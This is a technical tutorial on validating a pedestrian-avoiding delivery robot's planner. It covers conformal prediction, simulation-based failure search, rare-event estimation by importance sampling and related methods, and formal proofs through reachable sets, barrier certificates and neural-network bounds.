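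With $N=99$ and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.9 m, the robot must allow for the pedestrian being up to 0.9 m from the predicted path.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the recorded passes and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the tube is then wide. The 95% is an average over all conditions, so coverage can be lower in some of them. If four fifths of passes are dry and have 98.75% coverage, and the rest are wet and have 80% coverage, the average is still 95%.

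### When the planner changes the pedestrians

The robot's actions can break exchangeability. Suppose the developers record forecast errors for pedestrians near a robot that ignores those errors, use them to compute a tube, and then make the robot avoid the tube. The robot takes a different route and pedestrians respond differently, so the recorded errors no longer represent the errors in forecasting their movements.

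Binny and Dixit (2025, *Who Moved My Distribution?*) simulated this shift with vehicles that react to one another. With two vehicles and a tolerated miss rate of 15%, a tube that was calibrated only once missed 0.3% of positions, and it was so wide that some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles and a tolerated rate of 10%, a tube calibrated the same way missed 40.4%. The shift can therefore make a planner too cautious or not cautious enough.

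Their remedy is to drive with the new tube, record again, recalibrate, and repeat until the radius stops changing. Four rounds reduced the miss rate with three vehicles to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor each round. The guarantee applies once the radius settles, which is certain to happen only if each round changes behaviour less than the one before. With three vehicles, the version without retraining began to drift again when they ran it longer.

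Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, seek a guarantee for every round, including those before the radius settles. If $q_j$ is the radius measured in round $j$ and $\pi_j$ the sequence of actions used, the next radius must satisfy

$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\beta\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|,$$

where $\beta$ limits how far a change in the robot's actions can move a pedestrian. The larger the change of plan, the wider the extra margin. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the recorded data, each run in the next round is then safe with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

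In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian, this method maintained its coverage with a 90% target. When the tube was recalibrated without the extra margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in early rounds, and when it was calibrated only once, coverage stayed near zero. In a second test with quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions, so the margin made no difference to safety.

The proof holds only if there is a safe starting radius, a feasible plan and a valid $\beta$. For real pedestrians, $\beta$ is not known, and an estimate from data may not account for someone who panics. The method also fixes the whole sequence of actions at the start of each run, unlike a robot that replans 20 times a second.

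Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the radius while the robot drives. A simple version with a 5% target might add 9.5 cm after each miss and subtract 0.5 cm after each hit, so the radius stays steady on average when one prediction in 20 misses. *CoCoNav* adds a correction based on the accumulated number of misses. It guarantees that the long-run share of time steps with too little clearance is at most the target rate, plus a term that shrinks over time, plus the share of steps in which the robot overlooked a pedestrian or found no action that passed its check. This guarantee holds even if the robot's own behaviour causes the errors.

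A long-run share guarantees little for any one pedestrian, since all the misses could happen on the same wet evening. The shrinking term also falls slowly. If the tuning constant in front of it is 1, it still adds about 11 percentage points after a million steps.

In a test with changed conditions, the standard adaptive method repeatedly increased its radius to infinity, and the robot reached its goal in 20% of trials. With *CoCoNav*'s update, the robot reached its goal in every trial but had collisions in 20% of them, compared with 10% for the standard method. The main comparison used only ten trials per setting, so small differences in collision rate mean little.

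Designers can also cap the size of the regions so that the robot still has somewhere to go. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this with a 10% target, and states that the cap removes the coverage guarantee, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

Miss rates of 10% or 15% are far too high for a safety requirement. The basic method gives a finite radius only when $\alpha$ is at least $1/(N+1)$, so meeting the delivery robot's limit with a tube alone would again require hundreds of millions of recorded passes.

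## Finding failures in simulation and estimating their rate

A simulator can produce far more passes than anyone could record on a pavement. An evaluator can use them for any of the three tasks that Corso and colleagues group under safety validation: finding any failure (known as falsification), finding the most likely one, or estimating the probability of failure. If $x$ is a sequence of disturbances, $p(x)$ its probability density and $F$ the set of sequences that make the system violate its safety requirement, the three answers are

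$$\text{any } x\in F,\qquad \arg\max_{x\in F}\,p(x),\qquad P_{\text{fail}}=\int_F p(x)\,dx.$$

The density $p$ comes from the disturbance model, the probability distribution from which a test draws noise, faults and the behaviour of others. For the delivery robot, $x$ might be a list of 80 numbers, giving the pedestrian's sideways push and the sensor error at each of the 40 steps in a pass. A developer fixing a bug needs only an example of a failure, but an operator needs to know the failure rate. The current textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* (2026) by Kochenderfer and colleagues, covers finding failures (falsification) and estimating their probability in separate chapters.

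### Searching for any failure

Random trials spend nearly all their runs on passes where nothing goes wrong. Falsification uses the robustness value, the margin by which a run satisfies its requirement, to steer the search:

1. Simulate a pass with some disturbance and compute its robustness.
2. Change the disturbance slightly and simulate again.
3. Keep the change if robustness falls. If it rises, keep the change only occasionally.
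4. Repeat until robustness drops below zero, then save the disturbance as a counterexample.

Step 3 is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that makes the pass safer. Without this, the search can get stuck where every small change makes the pass safer, even though a large one would cause a contact. A rise of $\Delta$ in robustness is accepted with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. For a rise of 0.1, that is 37% when $\beta=10$ and 0.7% when $\beta=50$, so the search explores widely when $\beta$ is small and refines what it has found when $\beta$ is large.

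This method needs only the final robustness of each run, so it works with almost any simulator, but the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. Corso and colleagues describe ways to handle this growth. Las Vegas tree search tries long, extreme disturbances first, such as a steady hard push, and moves to shorter and milder ones if those don't cause a failure. A rapidly exploring random tree stores the simulator states it has reached, picks a random target state and grows toward it from the nearest stored state. The tree can reuse the first second of a pass for many different endings, but the simulator must be able to restart from a stored state or replay the run up to that state.

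A counterexample shows that the system can fail in the simulator, which is often unsurprising. For example, any moving robot will hit a pedestrian who dives under its wheels.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are also likely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game in which a learning agent picks the disturbance at each step and receives the reward

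$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the miss distance, $s_t$ is the state and $R_E$ is a bonus. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among failures, the agent's total reward is highest for the most likely one.

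We can divide the delivery robot's two-second pass into four intervals, in each of which the pedestrian drifts sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25 m. The total drift has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, as before, and a total of 2 m towards the robot causes a contact. A 2 m leap in one interval is eight standard deviations and lowers the log-likelihood by 8²/2 = 32. Four drifts of 0.5 m lower it by only 4 × 2²/2 = 8, which makes the steady drift $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion, times as likely as the leap. Falsification might return the leap, but adaptive stress testing favours the steady drift because it is more likely.

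The bonus $R_E$ must exceed 6 for the agent to score higher by causing contact than by avoiding it. Measured against a pass with no drift, the steady drift scores $R_E-8$, while leaving the pedestrian's motion unchanged scores −2 because the pass ends 2 m short of contact.

Many simulators hide their internal state, so Lee and colleagues let the agent choose only the seeds of the random-number generator. A tree search then repeats four steps:

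1. Start a new run and follow seeds already in the tree. At each node, choose the seed with the highest $Q+c\sqrt{\ln N/n}$, where $Q$ is the average reward that followed the seed, $N$ the number of visits to the node, $n$ the number of times the search has chosen this seed there, and $c$ a constant. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add a random new seed if the node has fewer than $kN^{\alpha}$ of them. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, a node with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.
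3. On reaching a new node, finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the seeds if their total reward is the highest so far.

Replaying the saved seeds reproduces the failure exactly, which helps developers find its cause.

When Lee and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, some searches ended without a near-collision. They could not tell whether no near-collision was possible or the search had missed one. Once the agent finds a failure, it uses the rest of the search to look for more likely versions of it, so it may return many variants of one failure and overlook another kind. The probability density of the most likely failure does not give the failure rate, which also depends on how many other sequences fail.

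### Counting failures directly

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw disturbances from the model, run the simulator and count. After $N$ runs, the standard error relative to the true rate $p$ is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pN)}$. To bring it down to 10% for the delivery robot, the evaluator needs

$$N=\frac{1-p}{0.1^2\,p}\approx\frac{1}{0.01\times 3.2\times10^{-5}}\approx 3.2\text{ million passes.}$$

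At two seconds a pass, that would take one computer running in real time about 73 days. At the operator's limit of 2.7 contacts per billion passes, the same precision would require about 37 billion passes.

The answer here is known in advance because the simulated pedestrian follows the planner's own Gaussian forecast. In a real evaluation, the disturbance model must come from other data, such as recordings of pedestrians, or the simulation will only reproduce the planner's prediction.

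A run of passes with no failures also limits the rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $N$ clean passes in a row is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

Three million passes without contact therefore bound the contact rate at about 1 in a million with 95% confidence. A single contact among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million. At the delivery robot's predicted rate, 3 million passes would contain about 95 contacts, so finding none would mean that the planner had overestimated the risk or that the simulated pedestrians behaved more safely than real ones. Showing that the robot meets the operator's limit would take about 1.1 billion passes without contact. If the developers change the planner after a contact, the count must restart because the earlier passes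 tested a different program.

The bound also depends on the formula. Corso and colleagues' survey illustrates the zero-failure case with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound. For 3 million passes without a failure, it guarantees only a failure rate below 7.8 in 10,000, which is almost 800 times looser than the exact binomial bound of about 1 in a million.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and reweights the results to recover the true rate. The evaluator draws $N$ samples from a proposal distribution $q$ and computes

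$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(x_i)\,\mathbb 1[x_i\in F],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $\mathbb 1$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A case that the proposal produces 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth of a failure. The ideal proposal contains only failures, in proportion to their true density. Every sample would then have weight $P_{\text{fail}}$ and a single run would be enough, but constructing this proposal requires knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$ already.

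For the delivery robot, let $y$ be the pedestrian's deviation in metres and centre the proposal on the contact boundary, at 2 m, with the same standard deviation of 0.5 m. Half the simulated passes now end in contact, and the weight works out as $e^{8-8y}$. Suppose six draws are 1.5, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6 m. The last three are contacts, with weights of 15.1, 3.0 and 0.3 in 100,000. Their sum divided by six is 3.1 in 100,000, which is close to the true value by luck, since the standard error with six draws is 87%. For a standard error of 10%, the evaluator needs

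$$N=\frac{1}{0.1^2}\left(\frac{e^{16}\,\Phi(-8)}{\Phi(-4)^2}-1\right)\approx 450,$$

where $\Phi(-z)$ is the share of a Gaussian more than $z$ standard deviations below its mean. That is 7,000 times fewer passes than direct simulation. If the robot passed at 2.9 m to meet the operator's limit, a proposal centred there would need about 670 passes instead of 37 billion.

Producing more failures does not always help:

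| Centre of the proposal | Passes that end in contact | Passes needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (direct simulation) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 m | 50% | 450 |
| 3 m | 98% | 3,200 |
| 4 m | over 99.99% | 1.1 million |

About 93% of the real risk comes from deviations between 2 and 2.3 m, because larger ones are much rarer. With the proposal centred at 4 m, 450 passes have only a one-in-eight chance of including any deviation in that range, so the estimate is usually far too low.

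The weights reveal this problem. With the 4 m proposal, a contact at 2.6 m has more than 120 times the weight of one at 2.9 m, so one or two passes determine the result. The effective sample size measures how evenly the failures share the weight:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

with both sums taken over the failures. The 2 m proposal has an effective sample size of about 80 from 450 passes. If a run of that size has an effective sample size of two or three, the evaluator should discard the estimate and choose a better proposal.

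### Cross-entropy and multilevel splitting

The evaluator could place the proposal by hand because the delivery robot's contact boundary is a single number. With 80 numbers and a complicated planner, nobody knows where the boundary is. The cross-entropy method moves the proposal towards it in rounds:

1. Draw samples from the current proposal and rank them by how close they came to failure.
2. Treat the closest 10%, say, as temporary failures. Once more than 10% are real failures, use the real ones.
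3. Weight those samples by $p/q$ and fit a new proposal to them.
4. Repeat until the proposal settles, then estimate the rate with the weights.

With a very large number of samples and a fixed standard deviation, the robot's proposal would move from 0 m to 0.88 m, then to 1.66 m and 2.11 m. The last position is about as efficient as 2 m. But a single Gaussian can describe only one cluster of failures. If the robot can hit someone on either side, the method may settle on one side, or stretch the proposal over both and waste many samples between them.

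Multilevel splitting does not fit a proposal. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the robot's case, 10% of pedestrians deviate by more than 0.64 m, 10% of those by more than 1.16 m, and so on through 1.55 m and 1.86 m. About 32% of the pedestrians beyond 1.86 m reach 2 m, so

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.32=3.2\times10^{-5}.$$

At each level, the evaluator discards the samples that did not reach it, copies the rest and perturbs the copies at random, rejecting any that drop back below the level. If the copies became fully independent, five levels of about 3,800 passes each would give a standard error of 10%. That is 19,000 passes, many more than 450 but far fewer than 3.2 million. In practice, copies resemble their originals, so the error is larger, and much larger if the failures lie in narrow regions that random perturbations rarely hit.

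### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard levels of splitting with gradual ones. Let $f(x)$ measure how safe a run is, with a failure when $f(x)\le\gamma$. The $k$-th distribution in the chain has the density, up to a constant factor,

$$\rho_k(x)=p(x)\exp\big(-\beta_k\max(0,\,f(x)-\gamma)\big).$$

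A pass that misses contact by 0.5 m keeps 37% of its original weight when $\beta_k=2$ and 0.7% when $\beta_k=10$. As $\beta_k$ rises, only failures keep their weight. At each stage the algorithm chooses the next $\beta_k$, resamples the runs according to their new weights, and moves them with a random walk that uses the gradient of $f$ to head towards more dangerous runs. It then estimates the fraction of total weight that remains from one distribution to the next, using a bridge distribution that overlaps with both, and multiplies these fractions together. A neural network learns a reversible change of coordinates that makes each distribution look roughly like a standard Gaussian. This increases the overlap between neighbouring distributions and helps the random walk move through awkwardly shaped regions.

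Sinha and colleagues compared four methods on six tasks, with 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs per estimate and ten repetitions. The errors below are square roots of the mean squared relative errors they report, so 10% means an estimate was typically off by a tenth of the true rate.

| Task | Failures per 100,000 | Direct simulation | Splitting | Bridge without network | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
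| Test function | 0.36 | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing agent 1 | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing agent 2 | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

For the racing agents, the figures include only the spread between repetitions, because 2 million direct runs were too few to estimate the true rate accurately.

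The mountain car has to gather momentum to climb a hill. Other researchers had proved that its controller always succeeds if the car starts at rest within a certain range of positions. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs. The failures form a thin, curved region, and splitting did worse there than direct simulation.

The rockets had to land within 15 m of a target in gusty wind described by 100 numbers, and fail less than once in 100,000 attempts. Neural bridge sampling gave enough confidence to conclude that even the better rocket missed this standard, but direct simulation did not. The racing agents had almost equal average scores, 903 and 899, but the one with the higher average had very bad races more than twice as often.

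The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because it counts a simulator run as one unit even if the run also has to supply a gradient. Many simulators cannot supply one, including the racing simulator, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical approximation to it. An error of 35% to 48% is still large, though small enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

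### Learned samplers and missed failure modes

A learned sampler chooses each disturbance in response to the current state instead of fixing all 80 numbers in advance, so it can push the pedestrian towards the robot only when the robot is close. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to choose disturbances so that the distribution of its simulated runs resembles the true distribution of failures. Each run's weight is the product, over all steps, of the disturbance's true probability density divided by its density under the network.

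They tested this on a controller that balances a pendulum against random torques and fails about twice in 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs per estimate, direct simulation had an average error of 103%, the cross-entropy method 52% and a single learned sampler 51%. Two samplers trained together had an error of 10%, because each learned to topple the pendulum to a different side. In early experiments, the method failed on problems where each disturbance has many dimensions.

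The single sampler's estimates were on average 51% too low because it consistently found one of the two failure modes and missed the other. The estimates varied by only two percentage points between repetitions, so an evaluator who judged reliability by that agreement would have trusted them.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the usual error estimate can fail to reveal that the proposal distribution misses some failures. In the paper's example, a Gaussian variable causes a failure if it is very high or very low, but the proposal covers only the high side. The true relative variance grows exponentially as failures get rarer, yet the variance computed from the samples almost always stays small.

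Suppose the delivery robot also hits pedestrians who step more than 1.75 m away from it, because it then tries to cut behind them. This happens in 23 of 100,000 passes and brings the true failure rate to 26 in 100,000. The proposal centred at 2 m on the near side still gives an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of 10% and an adequate effective sample size. The chance that any of its 450 samples lands in the second failure region is about 1 in 70 billion. If one did, its weight would be at least 3.6 billion, and the estimated probability would be at least about 8 million. Importance sampling is unbiased here only because its expected value includes that practically impossible result.

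Several checks can expose a missed failure mode, though none is certain to. The evaluator can restart the search from many different points, or run falsification separately and check whether the proposal covers every failure it finds. The evaluator can also run a modest direct simulation and compare its failure count with the importance-sampling estimate. In this example, 20,000 ordinary passes would contain about five contacts on average, compared with the 0.6 expected from the importance-sampling estimate. This comparison works only if the missed failures are common enough to turn up. Measuring how thoroughly the samples cover the space of disturbances is infeasible when each disturbance has 80 numbers, since trying just a high and a low value of each number would take $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, runs.

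As a stronger safeguard, Arief and colleagues train a classifier to draw a region that contains every failure, find the most likely points around its edge, and build a proposal distribution that covers them all. The method estimates an upper limit on the failure rate and assumes that any disturbance more extreme than one that causes a failure will also cause a failure. That holds for some systems, but a pedestrian who steps far enough sideways may avoid the robot.

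### Bounds for importance sampling

Mixing ordinary samples into the proposal, known as defensive sampling, limits the damage from a missed mode. If a fraction $\alpha$ of samples comes from the region where the evaluator expects failures and the rest from the disturbance model itself, no weight can exceed $W_{\max}=1/(1-\alpha)$. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this to derive a bound that holds for any finite number of samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

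$$P_{\text{fail}}\le\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{7\,W_{\max}\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the importance-sampling estimate and $\hat V$ the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The last term allows for failures that the samples may have missed.

That allowance requires many passes when failures are rare. Suppose the delivery robot's evaluator draws half the samples from the 2 m proposal and half from the ordinary model, and wants 95% confidence. With 450 passes, the last term alone is 3.8%, more than 1,000 times the true rate. Showing that the rate is less than twice its true value takes about 550,000 passes, whereas direct simulation with an exact binomial bound would typically take about 190,000. Importance sampling needs fewer passes than direct simulation when the bound must be tighter. Getting within 10% of the true rate takes it about 5.6 million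 passes, compared with 9.5 million for direct simulation. The figure of 450 passes is therefore valid only if the evaluator already knows that the proposal covers every important way to fail.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on more common failures. In a car-following task with a failure rate of 0.85%, their bound approached the true rate faster than the binomial bound. For a simulated quadcopter with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million samples gave an upper bound of 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without. The learned failure region missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because the ordinary samples could still include them.

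### Simulator faults and unavoidable failures

A search for low robustness will find faults in the simulator as readily as faults in the planner. For example, if the simulator throws a pedestrian into the air whenever a foot overlaps the kerb, the search may produce failures in which pedestrians step onto the kerb and fly into the robot. The evaluator can catch many such cases by replaying each failure and looking for impossible speeds or forces. Rerunning the failure with half the time step can also help, since a failure that then disappears may come from numerical error. Features missing from the simulator are harder to notice. The aircraft simulator that Lee and colleagues used left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots early, so they judged some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced to be even rarer in reality than their model predicted.

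These checks apply only to failures that the search finds. If the simulator doesn't model wet leaves, the search won't show that the robot skids on them, and statistics from the simulator's runs won't show that the leaves are missing.

Some failures are real, but no planner could have prevented them. Before calling a failure unavoidable, an evaluator should rerun the whole scenario with other planners, not just the last second. Suppose a robot is passing a van at 1.5 m/s when a child runs out from behind the van at 3 m/s, 1 m from the robot's path. The child reaches the path in 0.33 seconds. With a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a delay of 50 ms, the robot takes 0.8 seconds to stop, so no planner that took over when the child appeared could stop it in time. But if the robot had been passing the van at 0.5 m/s, it would have stopped in 0.3 seconds.

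Lee and colleagues automate this comparison with differential stress testing, which runs two systems side by side and rewards disturbances that make the new one fail but not the baseline. Every failure it finds is avoidable, because the baseline avoided it. But it can miss other avoidable failures, because the two planners may share a weakness. Unavoidable contacts aren't planner bugs, but they still count toward the estimated contact rate because they hurt the child too.

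### When the disturbance model is wrong

Sinha and colleagues assume that the disturbance model is known and warn that a wrong one could cause overconfidence. If the delivery robot's pedestrians have a standard deviation of 0.59 m, the contact rate is about 37 in 100,000, but a simulation that uses 0.5 m will still give 3.2 in 100,000. More runs will make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

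Importance sampling lets the evaluator test how much this matters without running the simulator again. The outcome of a simulated pass depends on what the pedestrian does, not on the probability of that behavior under the disturbance model, so the evaluator can keep the same 450 passes and recompute only the weights. Reweighting them for 0.59 m gives a failure rate of about 37 in 100,000, with a standard error still under 10%. The evaluator can try dozens of disturbance models this way, as long as the proposal covers the failures that matter under each.

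Only data on real pedestrians can show which model is right. Even if pedestrians' deviations are exactly Gaussian, 1,000 recordings leave a standard error of about 0.011 m on a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so the contact rate could easily lie between 2.1 and 4.6 in 100,000. That uncertainty is several times larger than the 10% standard error of 450 simulated passes, so more recordings would improve the estimate more than further simulation.

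## Proving safety within a model

A proof of safety covers every starting state and every disturbance that the model allows, including combinations that random draws would almost never produce, while simulation covers only the runs performed. However, the proof requires an exactly specified model and does not apply to anything outside it.

### A reachable set by hand

A reachable set contains all states that a system can enter from given starting states under given disturbances. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², but slopes and worn tyres can change the deceleration by up to 0.4 m/s² either way. Over a step of $h=0.25$ s, its position $p$ and speed $v$ change as

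$$p_{t+1}=p_t+h\,v_t+\tfrac12h^2a_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+h\,a_t,\qquad a_t\in[-2.4,-1.6].$$

After one step, the robot has travelled between 0.300 and 0.325 m, and its speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. After two steps, it has travelled between 0.45 and 0.55 m, and its speed is between 0.3 and 0.7 m/s. The robot always travels farther when it brakes less hard, so these limits hold even if the deceleration varies within a step. With the weakest braking throughout, the robot stops after 1.5²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.70 m, so within this model it can't hit a stationary obstacle 0.75 m ahead.

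Random simulation would rarely reach the edge of that range. If the two braking errors were independent and uniform, about 2.7% of runs would end in the last centimetre, and that share shrinks quickly with more steps.

The four numbers after step two describe a box that is slightly too big. It includes a robot that has gone 0.55 m and slowed to 0.3 m/s, which is impossible because the robot that went farthest braked least. Verification tools use enlarged sets like this because exact sets soon become too complicated to store. If the enlarged set doesn't touch the obstacle, the true set doesn't either, but if the enlarged set does touch it, the result is inconclusive. The extra states also carry into the next step, so over a long horizon the computed set can grow much larger than the true set.

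This method needs bounded disturbances. A Gaussian has no bound, so under the robot's own forecast a pedestrian's reachable set is the whole street. Assuming a top walking speed of 1.4 m/s gives a bound, but a pedestrian 2 m away could then reach the robot in 1.4 s, so we could not prove that a two-second pass avoids contact. We can prove the weaker claim that the robot can always stop before a pedestrian 2 m to its side reaches it, because the robot needs at most 0.99 s to react and stop, and the pedestrian covers at most 1.4 m in that time.

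Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from failure and lets the controller choose its best response. Let $V(x,t)$ be the largest safety margin that the controller can guarantee from state $x$ until the end time $T$, whatever the disturbance $d$ does. It satisfies

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min\Big\{0,\ \max_u\min_d\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x),$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state and $\ell$ the margin in a single state. From any state with $V\ge0$, some controller keeps the system safe. For the braking robot at distance $D$ from a wall, with no limit on the time, that means $D\ge v^2/3.2$. Most problems have no such formula, and the usual numerical solution works on a grid. At 100 points per dimension, four state variables need 100 million points and twelve need $10^{24}$. The guarantee is also only as good as the grid, unless the analyst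 bounds the numerical error.

### Barriers and certificates

A barrier function proves safety without following any trajectory. It is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

- $B(x)\le0$ in every starting state.
- $B(x)>0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $B(x)\le0$, then $B$ is still at most 0 after one more step, for every allowed disturbance.

A system that starts at or below zero can then never get above it. Take the earlier controller that reduced the growth factor to 0.8, and let a disturbance push the robot sideways by up to 5 cm per step:

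$$x_{t+1}=0.8\,x_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le0.05.$$

Suppose the robot starts within 0.1 m of its path and must stay within 0.3 m. The candidate $B(x)=x^2-0.09$ is negative at the start and positive beyond 0.3 m. The worst case for the third condition is $x=0.3$ with the largest outward push, which gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.29 m. This is still inside the limit, so the robot always stays within 0.3 m. With a limit of 0.2 m, the check fails because the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.21 m. That limit is indeed unsafe, since a steady outward push of 0.05 m would carry the robot towards 0.25 m.

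No general recipe exists for finding a barrier, but a good choice can greatly reduce computing time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes the nonlinear part of an annual "friendly competition" between verification tools. One task was to bound the sum of three chemical concentrations over 40 seconds. The four tools that computed reachable sets took between 25 seconds and almost two hours on each of the task's three versions. The three rates of change add up to zero, so the sum is constant, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X proved all three versions at once in 0.2 seconds. PRoTECT, a tool that searches for barriers automatically, accepts only polynomial equations, so it could not attempt the competition's car problem, whose equations contain sines and cosines.

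With random, unbounded noise, the third condition has to hold on average instead of always. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. If $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step in expectation, then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within }T\text{ steps})\le B(x_0)+cT.$$

With $c=0$, $B$ is a supermartingale and the bound holds for all time. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 m replaces the bounded push, and $B=x^2/0.09$, the expected next value of $B$ is $0.64B+0.01$, so $c=0.01$. For a robot that starts on its path, the bound over the 40 steps of a pass is then 40%, although the true probability is below one in 10 million. A sharper certificate, $e^{200(x^2-0.09)}$, whose expected value grows by a factor of at most 1.25 per step, lowers the bound to about 1 in 8,700. Both bounds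 are valid, so a high bound may reflect a poor certificate rather than a dangerous robot.

In finite abstraction, the analyst divides the state space into cells, bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other, and computes the worst-case risk in the resulting finite-state Markov model. The bounds must hold for every point in a cell. In the example above, a robot between 0.20 and 0.25 m from its path has a chance of 1.5 to 430 in a million of leaving the safe region at the next step, depending on its position in the cell, and a safety proof has to assume 430. Smaller cells narrow this range, but the number of cells grows as fast as in the Hamilton-Jacobi grid.

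### Bounds on neural-network outputs

When the controller is a neural network, the analyst also needs to know which actions it can produce from a whole set of states. Consider a network with two neurons, $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-x)$, whose output is $h_1+h_2$. For inputs between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, finds that each can reach 1, and concludes that the output can reach 2. It has lost track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same $x$. Linear bounds keep that information:

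$$h_1\le\frac{1+x}{2},\qquad h_2\le\frac{1-x}{2},\qquad\text{so}\quad h_1+h_2\le1.$$

If linear bounds are still too loose, the tool can split the input range and treat each part separately. It guarantees that no input in the stated range produces an output outside the bounds. This verification problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case time probably grows exponentially with the size of the network. For a controller, the tool must also repeat the calculation at every control step, starting from the previous step's slightly enlarged set.

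### Why planners are harder to verify

All these methods are easiest to apply to a fixed feedback law, a formula or network that maps each state to one action. A planner instead computes its action by solving an optimisation problem. A tiny change in the pedestrian's position can switch the best plan from passing on the left to passing on the right, and a tool that encloses both actions in one interval also includes driving straight ahead, towards the pedestrian.

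A sampling planner is also random. In each cycle, Trevisan and colleagues' robot draws 400 command sequences of 20 steps, with two commands per step, for a total of 16,000 random numbers. A proof about the planner has to cover all their possible values or bound their combined probability. If the program stops when its time runs out, the action also depends on how busy the processor is. The state also includes the plan left over from the previous cycle, which the planner uses as its starting guess.

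Planners that maintain a belief have the largest state. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) ran a robot that located itself by bumping into walls and whose beliefs had more than 10,000 dimensions. They argue that a single tree search handles safety poorly because avoiding a violation requires fast reactions, while reaching a goal and gathering information require long horizons.

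### Proving something simpler

One response is to verify a simpler policy and deploy that. Developers run the planner offline and train a small network to imitate it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the competition's report on neural-network controllers, includes a simple car model whose network learned from a model predictive controller. Three tools each took 7 to 11 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal within ten seconds. The proofs cover only starting states within a region 0.05 units wide in each direction. They also cover only the network, so they would not apply if developers deployed the original planner.

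Another response is to leave the planner unverified and check each plan before the robot executes it, however the plan was found. Geretti and colleagues report such a check for one planned car trajectory. Their model includes bounded errors in measurement and control, and a feedback controller that corrects deviations from the plan. Three tools took 32, 152 and 573 seconds to confirm that the car would not collide. The fastest solved an easier problem, because it treated the disturbances as unknown but constant. Even 32 seconds is 640 times the delivery robot's 50 ms cycle. These are general-purpose tools, and a robot could check plans faster using a cruder model with error margins computed beforehand, but the proof would then depend on those margins.

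Vahs and colleagues instead place a barrier function on the belief and use conformal prediction to bound the risk over a finite horizon. The robot can then compute each control input in real time by solving a small optimisation problem. The safety guarantee is probabilistic and depends on conformal prediction's assumption that the calibration data resemble later use.

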